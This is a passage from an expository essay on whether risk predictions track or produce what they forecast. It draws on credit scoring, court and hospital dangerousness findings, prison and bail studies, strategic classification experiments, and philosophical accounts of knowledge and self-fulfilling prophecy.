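Citron and Pasquale were therefore right that scores can create distress, but the evidence does not support the stronger view that scores mostly predict their own effects. Duarte and Fonseca detected no self-fulfilling defaults among Americans with clean records. For those with derogatory marks, they estimated that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and defaults is self-fulfilling, so at most 87% reflects information about the borrower. The true share could be much lower, since Purnanandam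 and Wirth's estimate would leave almost nothing. Some of that information may also result from earlier scores, because a woman who is deep in debt today may owe part of that debt to the interest rate she was charged under an earlier score.

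## What happens to people classified as dangerous

Courts have the same difficulty as lenders, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The best evidence on people classified as dangerous therefore comes from court rulings, new laws and arbitrary cutoffs that led institutions to treat similar people differently.

### Three meanings of "dangerous"

"Dangerousness" can mean a disposition to violence, a legal status that a court confers, or a statistical risk, such as a 30% chance of a new arrest within two years. A man who beats his wife and is never reported has the disposition, but may have a low risk of arrest and no court finding against him.

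The statistical risk also depends on which arrests count. Many studies of rearrest before trial combine serious felonies with petty misdemeanors, according to *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), which uses data on more than 15,000 felony defendants in New Mexico. If 30 of 100 defendants are rearrested, but only four of them for violence, the group's risk is 30% for any arrest and 4% for a violent one. A judge who hears only that a defendant is "high-risk" can't tell which risk the label refers to.

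Legal definitions of dangerousness may not help. *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, by the sociologist Henry Steadman, describes a 1971 New York law that required psychiatrists to tell courts whether certain mentally ill defendants were dangerous. The law defined a dangerous person as one whose presence in an ordinary mental hospital would be "dangerous to the safety" of patients, staff or the community. Judges agreed with psychiatrists' recommendations in about 90% of the competency cases Steadman was studying, so in effect the psychiatrists made the decision.

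### How a federal court finds someone dangerous

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows American federal courts to detain defendants before trial to protect other people. *United States v. Salerno* (1987), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, describes the procedure. Prosecutors can ask for detention for this reason only in certain cases, including those involving violent crimes, serious drug offenses and some repeat offenders. At a hearing, the defendant may have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and question the prosecution's witnesses. The judge considers the charges, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's background and how serious the danger is.

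To order detention, the judge must find by "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The judge must also put the findings and reasons in writing, and the defendant can appeal immediately. Unless he wins the appeal, he stays in jail until his trial, although no court has convicted him.

The act sets no minimum probability for a future crime. A finding of dangerousness also depends on what the court could do instead of detaining the defendant. A court with better electronic monitoring might find fewer defendants dangerous, even if they were just as violent.

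Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family. They relied largely on wiretaps and said two witnesses would testify that he had personally taken part in murder conspiracies. The judge ordered him detained, reasoning that the family's leaders had a strong incentive to continue a business that involved threats, beatings and murder. An appeals court held that the government could not detain people just to prevent future crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision and repeated its earlier view that there is "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct."

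In a dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that another court had since sentenced Salerno to 100 years in prison on unrelated charges, then left him on bail while he appealed. The law allowed this only if the judge found, again by clear and convincing evidence, that Salerno was not a danger to anyone. Marshall thought the second court had made this finding, with the government's consent, to keep the Supreme Court case from becoming moot. If he was right, Salerno was legally dangerous in one case and not in the other, although his disposition was presumably the same in both. His co-defendant Vincent Cafaro, whom the first judge had also found dangerous, was released on a $1 million bond after becoming an informant.

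Marshall also argued that the majority's reasoning would permit a night curfew for all unemployed people if Congress found that they committed much of the country's violent crime. Unlike such a curfew, the act requires evidence about the particular defendant. A risk score is closer to the curfew because it gives the same number to everyone with the same recorded features.

### The Baxstrom patients

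Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for an assault in 1958. In 1961 officials judged him mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora, a secure hospital run by the prison system. They kept him there after his sentence ended that December because state psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary hospital. In February 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection by not giving him the jury trial and judicial review available to other people facing commitment. A jury then decided he did not need to be in a hospital. He left in May and died in June during epileptic seizures.

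After the ruling, the state moved 967 patients, who had spent an average of 14 years in its two secure hospitals, to 18 civil ones. *Operation Baxstrom After One Year*, which counts 969 patients, reports that more than 200 had been released within a year and only seven had been certified as too dangerous for a civil hospital. According to Steadman, 26 of the 967 (2.7%) had returned to a secure hospital at some point by 1970.

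The figure of 2.7% understates how often the psychiatrists' predictions were right, because officials decided which patients to send back, and many patients who attacked someone stayed in civil hospitals. Steadman's team examined the records of a sample of 246 patients and found that 20% had some record of assault within four years. The team also followed 121 sampled patients who returned to the community, for an average of 28.5 months. Police arrested 21 of them (17%), and courts convicted nine (7%). Only three of their 17 convictions were for felonies.

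Steadman compared these patients with 359 others who had moved in the two years before the ruling, with psychiatrists' approval.

| First four years in civil hospitals | Moved because of the ruling | Moved with psychiatrists' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of men at transfer | 48 | 58 |
| Patients with a recorded assault | 20% | 6% |
| Patients released into the community | 49% | 36% |
| Released patients with a new arrest | 17% | 12% |

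The psychiatrists seem to have had some ability to rank patients by risk, since the patients they had held back were violent more often than those they had approved. But age could explain much of the difference, because the approved men were ten years older on average. The psychiatrists were much worse at judging the level of risk, since four in five of the patients they had held back had no recorded assault in the next four years. Nobody could have discovered this while those patients remained in secure hospitals, because staff could attribute their good behavior to the security.

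The results do not prove that the patients had never been dangerous. Many were middle-aged by the time they moved and may have been more violent when they first arrived. About half were still in civil hospitals in 1970, where staff could prevent some violence. Steadman denied that his findings meant the secure hospitals should close.

Officials would have found it hard to pick out the few patients who needed more security. The 26 who returned were younger than the rest and had more serious criminal histories. But more than 90% of the patients with equally serious histories did not return.

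A later analysis of 98 released patients counted only violence against people, including incidents that led to hospitalization instead of arrest. Fourteen of the 98 had been violent. Of the 36 who were under 50 and had a more serious criminal record, 11 had been violent, compared with three of the other 62. Detaining all 36 could have prevented the violence of those 11 patients, but it would also have meant holding 25 who were not violent.

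A forecaster who predicted that nobody would be violent would make 14 mistakes. Predicting violence from all 36 would produce 28, by missing three violent patients outside that group and wrongly accusing 25 people within it. Releasing everyone is better by that count, which treats an assault and an unnecessary detention as equally bad, a moral judgment that patients, victims and voters might well dispute.

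### Expert predictions in a death penalty case

In Texas, jurors deciding on a death sentence had to say whether there was "a probability" that the defendant would commit more violent crimes and remain a threat to society. In the case behind *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the prosecution called two psychiatrists, who based their predictions on hypothetical questions without examining the defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that jurors could hear such testimony. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented on the ground that such testimony "is wrong two times out of three."

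The rule based on age and criminal record was wrong about 25 of the 36 patients it selected, but it was still informative, because 31% of those patients had been violent, compared with 5% of the others. A hospital might reasonably use such a rule to decide whom to supervise more closely. It is a much weaker reason to execute someone, because most of the people it selects would not have been violent. An execution also prevents anyone from checking the prediction. The words "a probability" set no minimum, so one juror could answer yes at 31% and another could require 90%.

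### What a higher security level does

Prison officials also score inmates for risk and usually send those with higher scores to more secure prisons. Between November 1998 and April 1999, California tested a new scoring system by randomly assigning each inmate to the old system or the new one. Gaes and Camp (2009), in *Unintended Consequences*, studied inmates for whom the two systems produced different results. The random assignment placed 264 of them in the lowest of four security levels and 297 in the second-highest.

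After release, inmates from the more secure prisons were about 31% more likely to return to prison at any given time. Gaes and Camp suggest that grouping high-risk inmates together encourages reoffending. They also cite evidence that more secure prisons increase misconduct among inmates, whatever their own tendencies.

In *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (2017), the economist David Roodman questions how far this result can be trusted. Inmates in the more secure prisons served an average of 16 months, compared with 23 months for the others, and were a year younger when they left. It therefore isn't clear whether the result came from the harsher conditions in the more secure prisons or from the difference in time served.

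*Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (Chen and Shapiro, 2007) used a cutoff in the federal prison system. Officials gave inmates points for things like past violence and escape attempts. The guidelines recommended minimum security for up to six points and a higher level for seven or more, but officials could depart from them. Among people released in early 1987, 45% of those with four to six points had gone to a prison above minimum security, compared with 93% of those with seven to nine. Within a year, 22% of the lower-scoring group and 32% of the higher-scoring group had a new arrest.

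The placements changed the security level of only 48% of the inmates. If they caused the whole difference of 10 percentage points, they raised the chance of rearrest by an average of about 21 percentage points (10 divided by 0.48) for the inmates whose level changed. But inmates with higher scores may have been more likely to reoffend anyway. Chen and Shapiro therefore also compared inmates who scored six with those who scored seven, and found rearrest rates of 23% and 34%. This comparison included only 76 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

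Chen and Shapiro also looked at 56 inmates whom officials had placed in special facilities for medical reasons. The cutoff had not affected where these people served their sentences, and scoring above or below it made no apparent difference to their later arrests. Roodman thinks their finding is more likely right than wrong. If it is right, comparing people just above and below the cutoff would be a misleading way for officials to test the scoring system. The higher scorers would reoffend more often, and the system would seem to have identified a difference that the prisons had partly created.

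### Crimes before trial and crimes afterward

A person in jail cannot commit crimes outside it, so detention can make a prediction of crime self-defeating. If detention also makes the person more likely to offend after release, the same prediction can become self-fulfilling. Recent changes to bail laws provide evidence of both effects.

In January 2020, New York ended bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, so judges had to release many people they might previously have held. *Examining the Impact of Eliminating Bail on Recidivism* (Koppel and Ropac, 2025) measured how much rearrest rates changed in the New York City suburbs and upstate regions for people whose charges were no longer eligible for bail, then subtracted the change for people whose charges were still eligible. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' rates equally, such as a general fall in arrests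 during the pandemic.

Koppel and Ropac found that the reform had no overall effect on rearrest before trial, a period they capped at six months. But rearrests rose among people who already had another case pending, whom they classify as high-risk. Over two years, all the measures leaned toward fewer rearrests, and the fall in felony rearrests was statistically significant.

The pandemic may still have affected the two groups of charges differently. New York law also requires judges to consider the risk that a defendant will flee, so the study measures the effect of detention rather than the effect of a court's finding of danger.

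The immediate effect is clearer in California, where an emergency order during the pandemic set bail at zero for most misdemeanors and felonies. The Public Policy Institute of California's *What Happened When California Suspended Bail during COVID* found that the order raised the chance of rearrest within 30 days by 8.2 percentage points. The average before the order was 14.6%. The increase was concentrated in the first six days, when some of these people would otherwise have been in jail.

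Releasing lower-risk people seems to matter less. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses. The program reduced total hours in detention by 43%. Rearrests before trial rose by only 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance, but missed court dates rose by 3.3 points.

Bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami differ in strictness, and cases are assigned to them almost at random. *Guilty until proven innocent* (American Economic Association, 2018) describes how Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang used data on more than 420,000 defendants there to estimate the effects of detention before trial. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It had no net effect on future crime, but it reduced formal employment, by nearly 10 percentage points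 according to Dobbie and Yang (2021).

These estimates apply to defendants about whom judges disagree. They provide little information about someone like Salerno if almost any judge who heard the evidence would have detained him.

By leading to additional guilty pleas, detention can also raise a person's recorded risk in future cases without making that person any more violent. Koppel and Ropac define low-risk people as those with no prior conviction and no pending case. A man who pleads guilty to get out of jail can't be low-risk under that definition if the police arrest him again, even if he would have won at trial.

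A finding of no net effect can hide two large effects in opposite directions. In an invented example, a court has two similar groups of 1,000 defendants. It releases one group and detains the other for six months, and no defendant commits more than one crime.

| Crimes outside jail | First six months | Next 18 months | Full two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released group | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Detained group | 0 | 300 | 300 |

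An analyst who stops counting crimes after six months will conclude that detention prevented 100, while one who starts counting when the detained group leaves jail will conclude that it caused 100. Over the full two years, detention changed only the timing of the crimes. A model trained on what people do after leaving jail would rate detained defendants as more dangerous, even though the two groups were alike to begin with.

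Roodman found signs of this pattern when he reanalyzed data on 1,003 drug defendants in Washington, DC. An additional month of prison seemed to reduce the chance of rearrest during the first year but increase it by the end of the second. Over four years, the estimated increase was 2.1 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

A larger study in Chicago also found no lasting benefit. Its 25 judges sent between 26% and 47% of their defendants to prison, but for every judge, 60% to 70% of defendants were arrested for a new felony within five years. Roodman estimates from about three dozen studies that reducing imprisonment in the United States would on average have no net effect on crime outside prison. He calls this estimate uncertain because he found significant problems in seven of the eight studies he reanalyzed.

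Averages may also combine opposite effects of detention on different people. Koppel and Ropac summarize another 2025 study of New York, which followed people for 50 months after the state had restored bail for some charges. The ban that remained for other charges substantially reduced reoffending in New York City and made no difference elsewhere. People with no recent criminal history reoffended less after release without bail, while people with a recent history reoffended more, especially if they had a recent arrest for a violent felony.

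That study used statistical adjustments to make the people it compared similar, so it may have missed some differences between them. If its results are right, jailing people with no recent record makes them more likely to offend, so a court that wrongly classified them as dangerous would make its own prediction more likely to come true. But for people with recent violent arrests, detention seems to prevent more crime than it causes, even over four years, so their higher risk is not just a result of detention.

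### Lists of people likely to be involved in violence

Institutions can also act on a prediction without detaining anyone. In 2013 the Chicago police had a list of 426 people who, according to a model, were likely to be involved in shootings, as victims or offenders. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Jessica Saunders and colleagues, 2016) compared them with similar people not on the list. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

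Saunders and colleagues suggested that the police may have used the list to find suspects. If so, the list could have increased arrests without any change in who was shooting people. Another possibility is that people on the list committed more shootings than the comparison group, which could happen if the police knew something about them that the researchers' data did not include.

Johnson County instead used a list to offer mental health care to people at risk of arrest or jail. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) reports that 24% of the highest-risk people in a control group were later arrested. Among similar people who received outreach, the rate was an estimated six percentage points lower. The evidence is weak, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if outreach had no effect. But if outreach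 did prevent arrests, the county's predictions were partly self-defeating.

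## How people change when they learn how they are classified

The Chicago police and Johnson County acted on predictions about people who may not have known they were on a list. People who know how an institution classifies them can respond by coming to fit the classification better or by trying to escape it.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Kinds of People* (2006), gives multiple personality as an easy example. Around 1970 there were a few sensational cases of people who seemed to have several personalities, and some psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. More unhappy people then developed the symptoms that psychiatrists expected. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists added this to the standard description. They also came to believe that childhood sexual abuse caused the condition, and patients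 began to recover memories of abuse.

Hacking calls this a looping effect. A classification changes the people it covers, and experts then have to revise it to fit them. He stresses that this takes more than a name. Clinics, training weekends and television talk shows all helped to spread the idea of multiple personality. Credit scoring has similar parts. Banks and credit bureaus apply the categories, statisticians study the borrowers, and websites advise the public on raising a score.

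Autism diagnosis in schools is an example closer to credit and parole. Education officials pick out children with developmental problems and give them special services, and the criteria they use help define what counts as autism. The first count of autistic children, in London, found 4.5 per 10,000, and some later counts found as many as 40. Experts disagree about whether autism has become more common or they have widened the definition and become more alert to it.

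In 1999 Hacking distinguished "interactive" kinds, whose members respond to being classified, from "indifferent" kinds such as quarks. *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* (Tsou, 2025) quotes Hacking's conclusion that the targets of the natural sciences are stationary while those of the social sciences are "on the move". By 2006 Hacking no longer thought that interactive kinds form a distinct class, but he still believed in looping effects.

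### Why a moving target may still be predictable

Some plants and animals also change because of how people classify them. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, points out that growers keep marijuana in attics and wardrobes because it is illegal, which alters how the plants look. Hacking answered that people change because they are aware of how others describe them. Cooper replies that awareness is only one way for a kind to change. Only bacteria respond to antibiotics, and nobody concludes that bacteria are therefore not a natural kind.

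*Interactive Kinds* (Khalidi 2009) uses dogs as an example of a kind changed by classification. People probably began by regarding some wolves as tamer than others and breeding from the tamest. The descendants became a new kind of animal, and people then needed new categories for the breeds. The animals did not have to understand the classification to be changed by it. Hacking had said of tuberculosis that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words", but Khalidi answers that words rarely change people by themselves either, and that in both cases the change comes from how people act on the classification. This seems true of credit scores, which can affect borrowers who never see them.

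These objections matter for prediction because Hacking doubted that changeable categories could support reliable predictions. Cooper argues that if human categories do change unusually fast, they are less useful but no less real. Khalidi adds that looping can sometimes make a category more stable. Tsou thinks Hacking confused the effect of a diagnosis on a patient with a change that forces doctors to revise the diagnosis. A diagnosis of depression nearly always affects the patient's life, but doctors have to revise it only if many patients change in the same way. Tsou's best examples have a biological basis, such as the inherited disorder PKU. Doctors who diagnose PKU change what a baby eats, but the baby still lacks the same enzyme.

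Creditworthiness has no such biological basis, so Tsou's argument offers less reassurance to lenders than to doctors. If borrowers stay predictable, it must be for other reasons, such as lenders continuing to reward people who pay on time. In *Capricious kinds*, Laimann (2017) argues that the real difficulty with many human categories is that their members behave unexpectedly, not that the categories are unstable. These categories combine a base kind with a social status, which makes it hard to work out why their members change or stay the same. "Subprime borrower" is one such category, covering both a person's finances and how lenders treat her.

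Cooper concedes that "husband" is not a natural kind, because nobody can be a husband without certain words and rules. Default under European banking rules is similar. A lender doesn't need default to be a natural kind, but it does need to know whether next year's borrowers will behave like last year's. That depends partly on what borrowers do to improve their scores.

### Paying for a better score

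Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, surveys the field and credits Moritz Hardt and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2016. In the basic version:

1. The lender announces its rule for approving loans.
2. Each applicant works out how much approval is worth to her and what it would cost to change her features enough to get it.
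3. She makes the change if approval is worth more than it costs.
4. The lender applies its rule to the features she reports, without knowing what they were before.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600. Approval is worth $300 to each applicant, and raising a score costs $4 a point, so nobody will pay for more than 75 points. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 have a score of 600, 300 have 550 and 200 have 500. If given loans, 10%, 30% and 50% of these groups would default, respectively. The applicants with 550 will pay $200 each to reach the cutoff. Those with 500 would have to pay $400, so they don't try.

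The effect on the lender depends on how applicants spend the money. In Podimata's example of gaming, a person gets more credit cards, which may raise her score but doesn't make her more creditworthy. Paying off old debts could make her more creditworthy. Here we assume that it would lower the default rate to 10% among the applicants with a score of 550.

| What applicants with 550 do | Loans approved | Defaults | Default rate on approved loans |
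|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Get more cards (gaming) | 800 | 140 | 17.5% |
| Pay off debts (improvement) | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The gaming case illustrates Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. A score of 600 used to go with a 10% default rate, but it stopped doing so once people needed that score to get a loan. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models the improvement case, in which people's features change but the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same.

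The lender could respond to gaming by raising the cutoff to 650. Applicants with scores of 550 would then need to spend $400 to reach it and would give up, so the default rate would return to 10%. But the 500 applicants with scores of 600 would each spend $200 to reach the new cutoff. Together they would spend $100,000 to get loans that the lender would previously have given them without this spending. The lender would not notice this cost if it looked only at its default rate.

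If improvement cost $5 a point, it would still be worth paying for, but gaming would be $50 cheaper. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) describes people as typically acting dishonestly when it costs less than genuine effort. But the basic model overstates the incentive to game, because it counts only what the lender's decision is worth to the applicant. If defaulting would cost her $1,000, cutting her risk from 30% to 10% is worth another $200, so improvement would leave her $150 better off than gaming.

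The basic model also assumes that applicants know the lender's rule and their own features, but Podimata notes that they seldom know the rule in full. Two field experiments tested what borrowers do with the knowledge they have.

### Telling borrowers about their scores

In June 2015 Sallie Mae, an American student lender, began showing customers their credit scores on its website. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) followed 406,994 of its borrowers, whose average age was 25. About 90%, chosen at random, received quarterly emails explaining how to see their score. The rest could also see theirs but got no emails.

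After a year, 17.5% of the borrowers who received no emails had recently been at least 30 days late on an account. The rate was 0.7 percentage points lower among those who received emails, and their scores were 0.7 points higher on average. The difference in late payments was no longer statistically significant by the end of the second year, but the difference in scores mostly remained.

These averages are small partly because most people ignored the emails, which raised the share of borrowers who looked at their scores in the first year by only about eight percentage points. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, the people who looked because of them became about nine percentage points less likely to pay late, a surprisingly large effect for a web page. If the emails also reminded some people to pay their bills, the effect of looking was smaller. Repeated reminders don't seem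 to have mattered much, since borrowers whose emails stopped after three quarters did about as well a year later as those who kept getting them.

A survey suggests why the scores changed behavior. Borrowers who received emails were 3.4 percentage points less likely to overestimate their scores, but no better at recognizing which habits improve a score, which most people in both groups already knew. Some borrowers had apparently known how to improve their scores without realizing that they needed to. Only 3,511 people answered the survey, so this explanation is less certain than the fall in late payments.

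By a lender's standard, the borrowers seem to have become better risks rather than just gamed their scores. Payment history is part of the scoring formula, but paying on time is also close to what the score is meant to predict. Homonoff and colleagues found no significant change in how much of their card limits people used, and no clear evidence that they opened more cards. But the researchers had only the data that lenders report to credit bureaus. Some borrowers may have paid on time by using up savings, which would have made them look safer than they were.

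Late payments fell most, by 3.2 percentage points, among borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638. In the other nine tenths of the sample, they fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points. A warning may have come too late to help borrowers with scores below 600, because two thirds of their overdue accounts were already at least 90 days late.

### Loans sold to build credit

The second experiment tested a loan that people take out mainly to improve their credit records. When a member of the St. Louis Community Credit Union takes out the loan, the credit union puts $600 into a locked account and releases $50 after each of 12 monthly payments of about $54. The loan therefore costs the member about $48, and credit bureaus record the payments like those on any other installment loan.

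In *Credit building or credit crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022) studied 1,531 members who were interested in the loan. They let a randomly chosen half, approximately, open one immediately and told the others to take a short online finance course first. Staff often waived the course, and only six people started it, but the extra step still discouraged people. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group and 12% of the second had taken the loan. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making the loan easier to get.

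On average, easier access changed scores by −1.9 points, with a margin of error of about five points either way, and did not make people without a score significantly more likely to get one. But the effects differed when Burke and colleagues ranked members by how many installment loans they already had and how often they had recently applied for credit. After six months, easier access had raised scores by about 15 points in the lowest third and lowered them by about 17 points in the highest third. By 18 months there was no longer clear evidence that the effects differed.

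In the highest third, people fell behind more often, probably mostly on their other loans. The new payments were small, and $50 of each was returned immediately, but 64% of the members in the experiment had less than one monthly payment in their credit union accounts. The basic model of strategic classification does not allow for this result, because it assumes that people correctly judge what a change will cost them. Burke and colleagues suggest that some members were overconfident about making future payments or did not think about how short of cash they would be.

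The gains in the lowest third are harder to classify. Scores rose without any detectable change in late payments, which looks like gaming. But some people with almost no credit record may have used the loan to show lenders that they were already reliable. The data give some support to this view. Among members offered the loan immediately, the scores of those who took it improved by 11 points more than the scores of those who didn't. The loan had no effect on average, so most of that difference probably came from the kind of people who chose it. Burke and colleagues therefore recommend that credit bureaus report these loans as a separate category, so that lenders can use the information.

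A credit union that compared only buyers with non-buyers could easily have advertised the 11 points as a benefit of the loan.

### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguished several ways a model can affect what it describes, and *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* lists three of them. In "generic" performativity, people use the model. In "effective" performativity, its use changes what they do. In "Barnesian" performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, its use makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie also described "counterperformativity", in which using a model makes the world less like the model.

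His main example was the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options. A typical option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date, and the model calculates what that right should cost. Suppose the model calculates a price of $5 and the market price is $6. Traders who trust the model will sell the option, which pushes its price down toward $5. After the model appeared in 1973, traders in Chicago used it this way, and market prices moved closer to the prices it calculated.

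The fit worsened after the stock market crash of October 1987, when options that protect against large falls became more expensive than the model implied. MacKenzie suggested that use of the model may have contributed to this change. Some investment firms had used option theory to design a form of insurance that required them to sell as prices fell, and their selling may have deepened a crash that was almost impossible under the model. Many other things happened in the crash, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

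Both credit experiments support effective performativity. Borrowers paid on time more often when a lender drew their attention to their scores, and credit union members took out a loan because of how it might affect their scores. The experiments don't establish either of the stronger effects, because they didn't measure whether scores became better or worse at predicting default.

The results differ between groups of borrowers. Among Sallie Mae customers with scores between 600 and 638, learning about the score made late payment less likely, so the low score became partly less accurate as a prediction. Among credit union members who already had several loans, trying to raise a low score seems to have led to more missed payments, which is what a low score predicts.

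## Whether an accurate model is tracking a property or producing it

A lender can't tell from its files whether a borrower who defaulted as predicted would have defaulted anyway or did so only because her score raised her interest rate. Philosophers who study knowledge have worked on a more general version of this problem, because a belief can also be true without being knowledge.

### Nozick's conditions

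Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, sets four conditions for knowing something:

1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

Nozick says a belief that meets these conditions "tracks" the truth. Condition 3 excludes lucky guesses because, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations*, if a belief is true by accident, the person still holds it in some possible situation close to the real one where it is false.

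Nozick uses a case of Gilbert Harman's to show why condition 4 isn't redundant. Someone kills a dictator. The newspapers print the story, and then every paper and broadcaster in the country falsely denies it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have believed the denials if he had heard them, so Nozick is reluctant to say that he knows the dictator was killed.

A model has no beliefs and outputs probabilities, so the idea of tracking needs adapting. A score tracks a property if the score would have been different if the property had been different. Suppose a lender gives a woman a risk score of 0.6 because she has just lost her job. If she had kept the job, her application would have listed it and her score would have been lower.

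A forecast can track her default even though the default happens later and so cannot cause her score. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, gives the example of someone who sees lightning nearby and expects thunder. The lightning causes both the thunder and the expectation. If no thunder had been coming, there would have been no lightning and so no expectation. The lost job likewise causes both the score and the default. Tracking therefore requires less than measurement as Borsboom and colleagues define it, because they require the attribute to cause the reading.

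### Beliefs that cause their own truth

Nozick's conditions are less helpful when the belief causes the fact. In one of Barrington's examples, a man in the countryside doesn't know that a virus has killed everyone else. He believes in God and has always assumed that everybody does, which is now true because he is the only person left. If he had not believed in God, not everyone would have, and he would not have thought that everyone did. His belief meets all four conditions, but it is obviously not knowledge. According to Barrington, Nozick recognized the problem and admitted he could not solve it without an ad hoc addition. *Gettiering Goldman* also uses self-fulfilling prophecies as a counterexample to Alvin Goldman's older theory, under which knowledge requires a causal connection between belief and fact.

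A lender can be in the same position as Barrington's survivor. The woman in the earlier example can set aside $1,300 and would owe $1,200 at 20% interest or $1,400 at 40%. The lender predicts default and charges 40% if her score is 0.5 or more. She gets the 40% loan and defaults. To apply condition 3, we imagine the smallest change that would have let her repay and check whether the lender would still have predicted default.

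If her score was 0.51, the smallest change that would have prevented her default may be one fewer credit inquiry, which would have put her below the cutoff. The lender would not have predicted default, so its forecast passes. If her score was 0.9, the smallest such change may be another $100 in savings. The lender would still have predicted default, so its forecast fails. But she defaulted because of the interest rate in both cases, and the forecast passes in the case where her outcome depended on an arbitrary cutoff.

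A credit score can both track something about a borrower and help to produce her outcome, so it is clearer to ask about each separately. The score tracks something about her if it would have been different had she been different before the lender acted. It helps to produce the outcome if the same borrower would have fared differently with another score.

| Borrowers | Default rate with a cheap loan | Default rate with an expensive loan |
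|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 10% | 20% |
| Irregular income | 25% | 40% |

Suppose the lender uses its scores to give steady earners a low-interest loan and irregular earners a high-interest one, and 10% of the steady earners and 40% of the irregular earners default. The gap is 30 percentage points. If everyone had the low-interest loan, the gap would be 15 points, so the scores seem to produce half of it. If everyone had the high-interest loan, the gap would be 20 points, so the scores seem to produce only a third. Both calculations are correct. They differ because high interest raises the default rate more among irregular earners, so there is no single answer to how much of the gap the scores track and how much they produce.

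### The shopper's list and the detective's

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Both lists may say butter when the man has bought margarine. The shopper's mistake is then in what he bought, and the detective's is in what he wrote. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry titled *Intention*, explains that the shopper corrects the mismatch by changing what is in the basket, and the detective by changing his list. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

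By this standard, a risk score is like the detective's list. When scores and outcomes disagree, data scientists retrain the model, and nobody at the lender raises a reliable customer's interest rate to make her default as predicted. But Anscombe's detective does not influence the shopping. Suppose instead that he writes his list in the morning, as a forecast, and the shopkeeper sees it and stocks only those items. The list will match the basket, so the detective will hardly ever have to correct it, though he still would if it didn't match. Whether people would correct the list or the basket shows what they are using the list for, but not why the two match.

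Anscombe thought that some knowledge brings about what is known. Schwenkler's *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'* explains that she described people's knowledge of their own intentional actions as "the cause of what it understands". A shopper, for example, doesn't have to look in his basket to find out that he is buying butter. A lender whose prices cause defaults doesn't have this kind of knowledge of them, because it doesn't intend them and may not realize that it is contributing to them.

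An institution would sometimes do better to treat its forecast as a goal. Suppose an applicant's score determines the price of their loan, and their chance of default is 10% with a cheap loan and 30% with an expensive one. Either score would be accurate. Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, discuss beliefs that guarantee their own truth, where people may seem to lack any reason to hold one belief rather than another. More data would not help the lender choose, because the lender is deciding which score to make true. If it chose 10% for 1,000 such applicants and 150 defaulted, it could reasonably ask what had gone wrong with the loans before it changed the forecast.

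### What makes a prediction self-fulfilling

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens give a more exact account of predictions that make themselves true. Someone must treat the prediction as credible, and someone must use it. That use must then affect something sensitive to it, whether the person or only the record, and so bring about the predicted outcome.

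People can treat a prediction as credible without good evidence for it. King and Mertens list other reasons people rely on predictions, such as the predictor's reputation, other people's reliance on them, or a procedure designed around them. A loan officer may use a score simply because the bank's software requires one.

In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment in which they told teachers that a test had identified children who would make unusual intellectual progress. They had chosen these children, about 20% of the total, at random. Eight months later, the chosen children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the other children's. The proposed explanation was that teachers treated them differently. If so, the predictions helped produce the gains they forecast, even though they had not tracked any property of the children.

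Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. King and Mertens also include predictions that would have come true anyway. In their example, doctors predict that a coma patient will have a poor outcome, meaning death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. They therefore withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

- **Transformative:** With continued treatment, the patient would have recovered. The prediction changed the outcome.
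- **Operative:** The patient would have died anyway, but he actually died because the doctors withdrew life support. King and Mertens compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started one.
- **Self-securing:** The patient dies of his injury an hour before the doctors were due to withdraw life support. Their plan guaranteed his death but did not cause it.

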